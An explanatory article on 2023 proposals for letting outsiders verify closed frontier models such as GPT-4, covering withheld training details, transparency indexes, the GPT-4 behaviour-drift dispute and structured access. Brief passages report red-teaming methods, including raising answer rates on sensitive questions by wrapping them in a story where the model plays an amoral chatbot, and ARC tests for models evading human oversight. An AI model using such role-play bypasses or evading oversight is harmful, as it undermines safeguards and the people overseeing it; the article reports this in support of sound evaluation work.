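# Outside scrutiny of closed frontier AI models without public release: the proposals of 2023

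## What was withheld about GPT-4 and other closed models in 2023?

The developer of a closed AI model keeps its weights private. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run, alter and copy it. Without them, outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service and examine it only as far as the developer allows. These limits became a public dispute in March 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 and declined to explain how it had built it. GPT-4 was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best existing ones. Critics objected that nobody could verify claims about such a model, and several proposals followed for letting outsiders examine closed models without making them public.

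Closed models still lead the field. The four strongest models in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) were closed and the next four were open, according to its ranking of 1 September 2026.

### What goes into a model

A language model begins as a large network of weights with more or less random values. The developer runs training data, mostly text, through the network, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The architecture is the plan of the network, including how many weights it has. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training.

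Initial training produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples. Most customers use the model only through an API, an interface that lets a program send inputs to the model on the developer's servers and receive outputs.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company made the model in one paragraph. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the usual design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token, using public data, "such as internet data", and licensed data. The company then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. The paragraph ends by stating that the report gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's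 size), the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset, the training method, "or similar".

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these items, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", and didn't say which applied to which item. A training recipe could help someone build a dangerous copy, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, counted training code and settings among the components most open to misuse for that reason. Safety is a less obvious reason to withhold the type of chip. OpenAI may also have had a motive it didn't list for withholding training data. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, attributed developers' refusal to open their data to legal and reputational risk as well as competition; by then OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all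 faced lawsuits alleging that they had obtained training data in breach of copyright.

OpenAI withheld details even in the parts of the report that looked most technical. It said it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its error in guessing the next token, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It gave the form of the equation, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $L$ is the loss and $C$ the compute, but not the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. The test text came from OpenAI's internal code. The accompanying graph shows that the prediction was accurate, but it gives compute only relative to GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much was used.

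Outsiders still tried to estimate GPT-4's size from that graph. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a March 2023 paper, arrived at roughly 17 trillion weights under one set of assumptions. A model that large would have needed about 60 times the training data available for GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, and nobody could say where so much data had come from. On the assumption that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token, the same published evidence gave an estimate of about 1.1 trillion, roughly a fifteenth of the first.

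The withheld training data also matters for interpreting test scores, because a model that saw the exam questions in training may score well from memory rather than skill. OpenAI checked for this overlap and found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems. It ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally been included in the training set, so it dropped BIG-bench from the results. OpenAI was candid about these problems, but nobody can repeat the check without the training data.

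### From fully closed to fully open

A month before GPT-4 came out, Solaiman described six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open, based on how developers had released their systems between 2018 and 2022.

| Level of release | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and sometimes no word that the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | The model in instalments | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
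| Hosted | A web page or chat window on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | Queries from the customer's own programs, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything behind them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration |

GPT-4 belongs in the middle of this table. OpenAI withheld its weights, but the model was not "fully closed", because anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use it.

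Moving down the table makes research and auditing easier but control harder, and a developer can't move back up. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but someone leaked the weights twelve days after the hosted version appeared. With an API, the developer can monitor what people do and revoke their access.

Researchers who hold a model's weights save on fees. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that people who run a model on their own machines can also keep the same version for as long as they like and fine-tune it without restriction. GPT-4 allows neither, because nobody outside can host it. But Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model, needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors to run, which is more than many university departments can afford. A downloadable model may also not be fully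 open. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

### What a paying customer could see

OpenAI first offered access to the GPT-4 API through a waitlist. According to ITPro's *GPT-4 API is now generally available to paying customers* (2023), millions of developers had requested access since March. OpenAI opened the API to all existing paying customers on 6 July 2023, with new developers to follow by the end of the month. Customers could send text, up to about 8,000 tokens in the standard version, and read the reply. This is called black-box access because users can see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

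Customers could not yet fine-tune GPT-4, though The Decoder's *GPT-4 API now available to all* reported that OpenAI expected to offer this later in the year. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records that in November OpenAI previewed a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, whose new features included reproducible outputs. Reproducible outputs matter to anyone who wants to run a test twice and compare the answers.

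Some of OpenAI's own published results concerned a model that these customers didn't have. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, the company reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. It had run that test on the base model, whereas the API served the version fine-tuned for conversation. An outsider could give MMLU to the second model and get a number, but a different number would not have shown that OpenAI's was wrong. (For the exams OpenAI did use the fine-tuned model, so there the comparison is fairer.)

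Customers also could not be sure they were testing the model alone, because developers put filters around a model that screen or rewrite its inputs and outputs, and they can change these filters quickly. Harrington and Vermeulen give the example of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, where a filter added words to users' prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. By the spring of 2024, when Harrington and Vermeulen did most of their research, OpenAI also showed API users the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Outside researchers still often had no access to base models or filters, and they had no access to the leading developers' training data.

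Outsiders could occasionally work out a withheld fact through the API. EleutherAI, a research collective, had used its own test software to determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was serving. Such inferences require some luck and a developer willing to leave the necessary outputs visible.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

People use these three words loosely for any testing by outsiders, but they name different jobs.

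An evaluation measures some property of a model on set tasks. On OpenAI's simulated bar exam, for example, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of human test takers, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

Red-teaming is an attempt to make a model fail or behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults. A tester might ask for instructions for making a poison, be refused, and then present the same request as a chemistry lesson. OpenAI brought in experts from various fields to red-team GPT-4. Red-teaming by people outside the company is usually called external red-teaming.

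An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Harrington and Vermeulen cite audits that found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open dataset that some developers had used for training. The standard in those audits was criminal law, which the auditors could apply because the dataset was open.

Red-team and audit results don't carry the same weight, because a red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that there is nothing to find, whereas an audit is supposed to end in a verdict. Directly after the list of omissions, OpenAI said it was "committed to independent auditing of our technologies", but the plan it attached to this was narrower. It would give further technical details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Advisers on what to publish need not check anything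 that OpenAI had already claimed.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, October 2023) gives the best available measure of how unusual OpenAI's silence was. (A "foundation model" is a general-purpose model on which others build products.) The index scored ten developers, each on its leading model, against 100 yes-or-no questions: 32 on the resources behind the model, such as data, labour and compute; 33 on the model itself; and 35 on its distribution and use. Two researchers answered each question separately, using only public information. They agreed about 85 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores. Eight did, and gained 1.25 points on average.

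The mean score was 37 out of 100. Meta came top with 54 for Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, and Amazon came last with 12. GPT-4 came third with 48, the highest score of any closed model (Fortune, 2023).

GPT-4 earned 7 of the 32 points for the resources behind the model and 41 of the 68 points for everything else. OpenAI got full marks for describing the model's capabilities and 14 per cent for compute. Closed developers averaged even less on resources, at 9 per cent, against 53 per cent for open developers. Eight of the ten companies did not disclose the size of their model. OpenAI was therefore typical in what it withheld, and disclosed more than most closed developers about the rest.

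The index also bears on the competition argument. For 82 of the 100 questions, at least one company had already published an answer, and Bommasani and colleagues concluded that such openness was unlikely to seriously damage a business. Their point is fair for documentation and usage policies but weaker for training data and compute, where the most forthcoming companies were those that had already chosen to release their weights.

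A high score can be misleading, because the researchers gave a point for disclosing a fact, whether or not it was flattering, and did not try to verify it. Some points were also easy to earn. A company could get one for a vague description of what its model could do.

In the second edition, published in May 2024, the mean score rose to 58, partly because companies now submitted their own reports. OpenAI still did not disclose the size of GPT-4's dataset. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) lists it as "Not disclosed" and justifies the score of zero by quoting the sentence from the 2023 technical report.

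In the latest edition, from December 2025, the mean score fell back to 40.69 across thirteen companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95, the highest score so far, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. OpenAI's score fell 14 points in a year. Among the six companies included in all three editions, OpenAI and Meta held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025. OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, a check that OpenAI had at least described for GPT-4.

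Part of the fall comes from changes to the questions. Wan and colleagues made them stricter and kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, so the scores of 37 in 2023 and 41 in 2025 are not directly comparable. Companies' willingness to take part is easier to compare. In 2024, 74 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, and in 2025 only 30 per cent did, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary.

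By the end of 2023, there were three responses to the secrecy, all of which left the weights with the developers. In June 2023, three developers pledged to give the British government access to their models. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts. On 31 October 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager set out what outside research would need from structured access, an idea of Toby Shevlane's. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes structured access as controlled interfaces through which a developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and withdraw access.

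## What did critics mean by saying that claims about closed models could not be verified?

Critics in 2023 used the word "verify" for several different things. Some wanted to run an experiment again and get the same answer, while others wanted inspectors inside the company. Put together, their texts ask for five conditions:

- a repeatable test, which someone else can run on the same version of the model
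- enough information about the model, especially its training, to interpret the result
- access deep enough for the claim in question
- a checker who is independent of the developer
- findings that other people can see and challenge

None of the critics set out this list. Some would have settled for less, and at least one wanted a good deal more.

The phrase "verifiable claim" was in use before GPT-4. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) used it for "falsifiable statements" whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. (Two of the paper's five lead authors worked at OpenAI.) The paper set aside the stricter computer science sense, in which verification means mathematical proof, so a claim can be verifiable under its definition even if no one can be certain of it.

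A promise to "take safety seriously" fails this definition because it's too vague to be proved false. OpenAI's MMLU score for GPT-4 is specific enough to test, but nobody outside the company could collect evidence for or against it without access to the base model. Most of the complaints in 2023 were about claims like that one. Benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions, is a different complaint. So is the opacity of neural networks, which are hard to understand even for people who have the weights.

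### A repeatable test

One Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, a model that wrote computer code, by that Thursday. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers at Princeton University, objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They had found 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in the abstract, and thought there were more because they had searched only one archive.

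They argue that a second team can check one of those experiments only with the exact model that the first team used. If the second team repeats the experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the newer model behaves differently.

OpenAI responded that researchers could apply to keep using Codex. Kapoor and Narayanan objected in AI Snake Oil that the company would decide who counted as a researcher, and that access would last only "for a limited period of time", with no length given. OpenAI offered fixed versions of its newer models, called snapshots, but kept each one for only three months, which is less time than many papers spend in peer review.

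Rogers (2023) took up the same problem in April in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*. Anna Rogers works on natural language processing, the field that studies language models, and wrote mainly for its younger researchers. She thought frozen versions might solve the problem but saw hardly any incentive for companies to keep them. She also pointed out that outsiders didn't know which changes led a company to give a model a new version number, and that the filters around the model probably changed all the time.

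A repeatable test was the least intrusive of the critics' requests. A company can let people repeat a test by keeping the old version of its model running, without revealing anything about how the model works.

### Enough information about the model

Even a result that anyone can repeat may be hard to interpret. Rogers gave the example of reports that ChatGPT could play chess, badly. If its training data included a lot of chess, it's no surprise that a program that predicts text can produce a plausible next move, and researchers have learned something about the data rather than about language models. Similarly, a researcher whose new method beats GPT-4 can't say whether the method, the size of the model, or the data made the difference. Rogers also quoted a post in which Sasha Luccioni, another researcher, wrote that ChatGPT could be "3 raccoons in a trenchcoat" for all outsiders knew.

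Rogers called a model open only if people could download it, run it offline and share it, if each version came with a description of its data, and if it was "reasonably reproducible", meaning that someone with the right hardware could rebuild it from what the developer had published. BLOOM met this standard, although rebuilding it would take a supercomputer. GPT-4 would still have fallen short if OpenAI had published only its weights.

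She drew a fairly modest rule from this, that reviewers shouldn't insist that authors compare their work with a model that is closed or that nobody can reproduce. She accepted that companies may keep their products secret, provided they give up the role of scientific researchers.

Brundage and colleagues had asked for less disclosure. They thought developers had "justifiable concerns" about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse, and proposed that auditors see the private material under secure conditions. OpenAI could then have described GPT-4's training data only to an auditor. That would be enough to check a company's claims, but it wouldn't help Rogers's readers, who needed the information for their own experiments.

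### Deep enough access

How much of a model an outsider needs to see depends on the claim being checked. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (NTIA, 2024) drew on the replies and concluded that inputs and outputs may be enough to tell whether a system discriminates unlawfully. A researcher could submit the same loan application under different names and compare the answers.

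Auditors need more access to test for dangerous uses. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told the NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate the access of someone who had stolen the model's architecture and weights. A thief could retrain the model to stop refusing requests. An auditor who can only send questions through the API may be measuring how well the model refuses rather than what it could do after such retraining.

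Other critics also wanted access to vary. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group urged the government to mandate "varying levels of visibility into different components" of consequential systems and to look hard at the industry's "no audit" provisions. The researchers who lost access to Codex, by contrast, could mostly have continued their work with black-box access to the old model.

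### An independent checker

A company that reports on itself has an obvious reason to slant its reports, so Brundage and colleagues proposed outside auditors, who would have reputations to protect. One of the four forms of audit they described, though, was internal, with at least some of the results published afterwards.

Researchers worried about dangerous capabilities put more weight on independence. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy* called for independent expert auditors with access to the models and strong incentives to find flaws rather than "tick boxes". These auditors would run set tests, explore freely and try to provoke harmful behaviour. ARC suggested to the NTIA an approach copied from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside every major bank in the city.

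ARC had already begun testing models. Beth Barnes, who ran its evaluations project, described it in March 2023 as a third-party evaluator working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The project looked for signs that a model could gain resources on its own and evade human oversight. Barnes wanted developers to run such tests before they released a model or scaled it up. The five conditions do not include this requirement about timing. Researchers who test a model after its release can correct a paper, but they cannot stop the release.

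The project later became METR, an independent organisation. Its page, now on METR's site, stated that it had not yet completed an "authoritative evaluation" of any model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* later repeated the point, stating that nobody should consider METR to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, because those tests were "informal pilots". An outside tester's name in a company's report is therefore weak evidence that anyone has checked the company's claims.

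Not everybody thought the checker had to be independent of the developer. Five Stanford and Princeton researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, made a submission to the NTIA, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023). They wanted the government to require every developer to run an access programme for outside researchers. But they were willing to consider arrangements in which evaluations needed the developer's consent, which could let a company turn away the researchers it least wanted to hear from.

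### Findings that others can challenge

The same submission is the clearest source for the demand that findings be public. Stanford HAI said that a useful public evaluation should provide a clear method with defined measures, results for each model that are easy to inspect, and the individual answers behind the totals. It wanted this for closed models as well as open ones. The individual answers matter most in a dispute, because readers can use them to recalculate the totals or notice that the questions were badly chosen.

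The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US advocacy group, used more legal language. Its *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) included "contestability" among the aims of mandatory audits and asked for clear legal standards with enforceable remedies. CAIDP wanted people to be able to contest a decision and obtain a remedy, which goes further than a researcher's wish to check the calculations.

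Brundage and colleagues treated publication as something auditors might do to increase confidence in their work. A confidential audit could therefore meet their definition of verification even if everyone else had to trust the auditor.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A dispute in the summer of 2023 tested most of these conditions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version the same 500 questions on whether a number was prime, 100 sensitive questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, and 50 easy programming problems.

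| Share of questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers: correct | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programming: code accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

On a fourth task, 467 visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points.

The drop in accuracy on prime numbers got the most attention. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT's accuracy on a simple maths problem had fallen from 98 per cent to 2 per cent. The prompt had told the models to reason step by step. When asked whether 17,077 was prime, GPT-4 in March set out four steps and correctly concluded that it was. In June it answered only "No". Its average reply on this task had shrunk from 821 characters to about four.

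Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They then ran the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. In March, GPT-4 nearly always called these prime as well, and in June it nearly always called every number composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent on an even mix of primes and composites, so GPT-4 would have done about equally badly on such a mix in March and June.

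They also looked at the model's working. For 19,997, the March version's answer listed every prime up to 139 as a possible divisor and stated that none divided the number, but showed no divisions.

AI as Normal Technology distinguished capability from behaviour. A capability is something a model can do given the right prompt, while behaviour is what it actually does with a particular prompt. Models get their capabilities mostly from their initial training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can change behaviour a great deal. AI as Normal Technology argued that the study had found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

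The programming result supports them. By June GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge accepted only pure code. Chen and colleagues removed the marks for an expanded version of their paper and found that GPT-4's pass rate had risen from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June. In another test in the expanded version, the models had to count "happy numbers", an arithmetic puzzle. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 per cent when it was told to think step by step, but rose from 27 to 32 per cent without that instruction. The June version had mostly stopped following the instruction.

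Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps went a little far in calling all the models "equally awful" at identifying primes. Chen and colleagues showed in the expanded paper that GPT-4 in March correctly rejected some easy composites, such as 16,450, which is even. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately left such numbers out of their reply. The March version also attempted some real arithmetic, though not always correctly. For example, it found a remainder when dividing 4,323 by 3, although the answer is exactly 1,441.

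The changes were still larger than chance would explain. Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on an opinion survey. For the March snapshot, 2.8 per cent of answers differed between runs, and for the June snapshot, 7 per cent did. Between the two snapshots, 27 per cent differed. A small change in formatting would also have broken software that expected a lower-case "yes". Told to answer yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5 per cent of the time in March and 0.5 per cent in June, because it had begun to write "Yes" with a capital letter.

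Outsiders could check this much because three of the five conditions held. OpenAI still offered both snapshots, so the test was repeatable. Neither team worked for OpenAI. Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor thanked them for making the experiments easy to reproduce. Another team found the mistake about the primes because it could rerun the test with different numbers.

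The argument stalled because two conditions, information and depth of access, were not met. James Zou, who co-wrote the study, is quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023) as saying that outsiders "don't actually know" how the model, its architecture or its training data had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that fine-tuning might have exposed one version to more primes and the other to more composites, but this was a guess. They inferred from how developers usually work that capabilities stay much the same. That is probably right, but they couldn't test it on GPT-4's base model, and finding no evidence of a loss did not show that there was none.

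Some users suspected OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse on purpose to save computing costs. The company denied it, and Matei Zaharia, another of the study's authors, confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting it, as AI as Normal Technology reported. OpenAI's denial could in principle be tested, but only with evidence held inside the company. In a blog update on 20 July, quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, OpenAI staff conceded that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse". In his blog entry *20th July 2023*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined but thought the lack of release notes and transparency might be "the biggest story here".

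### Can researchers still study a closed model?

Rogers wrote that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied" for research. The prime number dispute suggests this claim is too strong. Without seeing GPT-4's weights, two teams outside OpenAI established how it answered certain questions in March and June, and one team corrected the other's interpretation of the results.

Some claims can be checked from a model's outputs alone. If a model produces a working program and others can get the same result, then it can write that program, however it learned to. Rogers herself accepted that GPT-4's performance was an "existence proof" of what some combination of current methods and data could achieve. Hidden filters may not be a drawback when the claim is about a product, since a study of what ChatGPT tells its users should include the filters those users encounter. Rogers called independent analysis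 of commercial systems "strictly necessary" and recommended studies of how far people trust a chatbot's answers, which don't require access to its internals.

Black-box tests are much weaker at showing that a model can't do something. In June, GPT-4 directly answered only 5 per cent of the sensitive questions that Chen and colleagues asked. When they put the same questions inside a story and told the model to play an amoral chatbot, it answered 31 per cent. Another wording might have raised the rate further. A low rate of harmful answers therefore can't establish that a model is safe, which is why the safety researchers wanted deeper access.

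*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* takes a position between these views. It calls current closed models "generally ill-suited" to science, with notable exceptions, and recommends that researchers identify what could mislead them, explain how they dealt with it and justify their choice of model. That is more practical than a ban, and many researchers have kept using closed models. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed more than 130 publications based on closed models for *The Use of Open Models in Research*, alongside more than 250 that needed a model's weights. Researchers evidently find closed models useful, but these counts don't measure whether the resulting papers are sound.

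Outsiders also need enough computing power to check companies' claims. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) found that the share of notable large-scale models built by academic laboratories fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. They therefore expected universities to contribute less to the scrutiny of such models. Brundage and colleagues had already recommended that governments pay for much more academic computing power so that researchers could do this checking.

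## What was structured access, and what did researchers say they needed?

Toby Shevlane, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Oxford on how scientists contribute to the spread of AI, introduced the idea of structured access before GPT-4's release, in a book chapter titled *Structured access* (2022). At the time, developers mostly either published a model for anyone to download or kept it entirely private, as they had with many of the most capable models of 2021. Shevlane wanted outsiders to use and study a model while the developer kept control of it.

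### Shevlane's proposal

Shevlane defined structured access as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user", which the developer sets up "through technical and often bureaucratic means". The controls are meant to stop people from using the system harmfully, whether intentionally or not, and from getting around the restrictions by altering the system or making their own copy.

Shevlane's main example in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a blog post summarising the chapter, was the GPT-3 API. OpenAI's rules barred customers from using the model for targeted political advertising, among other things. The company could enforce these rules because it ran GPT-3 on its own servers.

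Researchers had already learned a good deal about GPT-3 from its inputs and outputs, including its biases and how truthful its answers were. Shevlane thought developers should give researchers special logins with deeper access than commercial users had. Developers could also offer checkpoints, copies of a model saved earlier in training, so that outsiders could study how its abilities developed. Researchers might also analyse a model's internal workings remotely, without seeing the weights.

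Shevlane argued that this would help the companies too, because no company working alone could find every safety problem in a very large model or persuade potential users to trust it. He added that universities were falling behind in building such models but were well placed to study them.

### Why not publish the weights?

The main argument for structured access is that publication can't be undone. Shevlane cited the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see what a technology does to society, it's too late to change course. If a model kept on the developer's servers turns out to help criminals, the developer can restrict what it does or switch it off. Hosting a model this way also gives governments and civil society time to prepare safeguards, as Bucknall and Trager (2023) argued in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*.

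This argument is about proliferation, the spread of dangerous abilities to people who couldn't have built them, which hosting a model only partly prevents. In early 2023 several teams cheaply improved small models by fine-tuning them on the outputs of more capable ones. Bucknall and Trager concluded that even letting people send prompts and read replies can contribute to proliferation. They also worried about disclosing facts about a model, such as its size, which would give rivals a target. Taken strictly, the argument would rule out selling API access at all. Developers evidently accept some proliferation risk to serve paying customers, so that risk alone is a poor reason to refuse researchers the same access.

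Advocates of open release had their own safety argument. In a 2021 essay on why to release a large language model, Connor Leahy of EleutherAI wrote that some important safety research "can only be done with access to large, pretrained models". Structured access can meet this need if the developer lets the right people in. But the developer can also refuse access or withdraw it, as OpenAI did when it retired Codex at three days' notice.

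A larger withdrawal came in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the White House barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June, and the company responded by disabling both for everyone. Some early users of Mythos kept their access. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that it wasn't clear how Anthropic was choosing them, and that the company was in effect deciding case by case.

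Shevlane counted the power to withdraw a model as a benefit, and it does help limit misuse, but it also makes a closed model a risky subject for a three-year research project. Shevlane's chapter discussed the related objection that structured access centralises power. In response, the blog post suggested that a neutral third party could decide which uses to allow, and that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them. These measures would limit a company's discretion but wouldn't necessarily make access more secure, since the order in June 2026 came from a government.

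### Five kinds of access

Shevlane left open how much access researchers needed. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager, both affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI and advised by Shevlane, tried to identify "minimally sufficient access", the least that would let a researcher do the work. They first sorted access into five categories, then checked what the three main developers offered API customers on 10 August 2023.

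| Category | What the researcher can do | Example of research | On offer in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically, see the probability of each possible next token, change how the program picks one | Testing image generators with made-up words | Prompts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; probabilities from OpenAI only |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, on examples or with rewards | Training a model to estimate whether it knows an answer | OpenAI only, for base GPT-3 models |
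| Inspecting | Read the weights, or the activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) | Searching the activations for signs that a statement is true | Nothing |
| Modifying | Change weights or activations while the model runs | Editing a fact stored in the model | Nothing |
| Information about the model | Learn about the training data and design, or compare checkpoints and related models | Using checkpoints to see when an ability appears | Related models from OpenAI and Anthropic |

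The five categories contain 19 separate forms of access. Customers could get five of them from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google.

Shevlane had described GPT-3 as becoming "a very researchable artefact", partly because OpenAI had started to offer embeddings, lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Bucknall and Trager didn't count this as inspecting the model. The feature converted a user's text into numbers, but it didn't show what happened inside a model while it produced an answer.

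Researchers can sometimes modify a model without inspecting it. In ablation, they switch off part of the network and watch how the answers change, without needing to know what numbers were there before. They can also train a probe, a small program that looks for a pattern in the activations, without reading the activations. A developer could therefore allow some work on a model's internals and still keep the numbers secret.

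### What 66 papers had used

Bucknall and Trager then collected 66 papers on AI safety and recorded how each paper's researchers had accessed the models they studied. In the table, "internal" means the researchers or their organisation had built the model.

| Researchers' affiliation | Internal | API | Open-source | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company or private lab | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 37 |
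| University | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Collaboration between the two | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Company researchers mostly studied their own employers' models, and academics mostly studied models they could download. Only six papers relied on an API alone.

The subject of the research made a large difference. Evaluation papers accounted for five of the six API-only studies. None of the 19 alignment papers used an API. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people want, and almost three-quarters of these papers involved fine-tuning. None of the 25 interpretability papers, which try to explain how a model works inside, relied on an API alone either. (The other seven papers were on robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs.)

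The totals are a poor guide to AI safety research as a whole because of how Bucknall and Trager built the sample. Of the 66 papers, 30 were published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, and the other 36 cited one of those. A search that starts from five private organisations will find many papers by company staff about company models. Bucknall and Trager also left out work they considered social or political science, which probably excluded much of the research on how language models affect people. They gathered the papers between 3 and 7 April 2023, about three weeks after GPT-4's release, so hardly any could have studied it.

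The difference between company and university researchers is more informative than the totals. Even there, 18 university papers is a small number.

### What the interviews added

Bucknall interviewed 12 AI researchers, most for about half an hour, because a survey of published papers would miss the projects that researchers gave up. Six worked at universities, four at companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies. By subject, six worked on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability.

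Seven of them, all academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they took on. One had wanted to compare training a model on examples with training it on human feedback, but OpenAI's API supported only the first. Another said their lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations".

Eight interviewees complained about missing information. One said people had been halfway through an analysis when the model behind the API changed without notice. Another team didn't know what OpenAI's fine-tuning service did. They suspected it trained only a small part of the model, so they trained a second model the same way to make the two comparable. They couldn't check this guess, and if it was wrong, the comparison was flawed. Some interviewees were more positive. OpenAI had recently published a list matching the models in its papers to the names in its API, which one interviewee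 called "hugely helpful".

Researchers working on evaluations were the most content, saying they still had plenty to learn from prompts and replies alone. However, a PhD student pointed out that running enough prompts for a statistically sound result could get expensive.

Seven of the 12 mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models. One example was variable binding, in which a user tells the model that X stands for sunflowers and then keeps talking about X. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large downloadable models struggled. Researchers who wanted to know how a model does it could therefore look inside only the models that did it badly. This obstacle has shrunk as downloadable models have improved, but it remains for any ability that only the newest closed models have.

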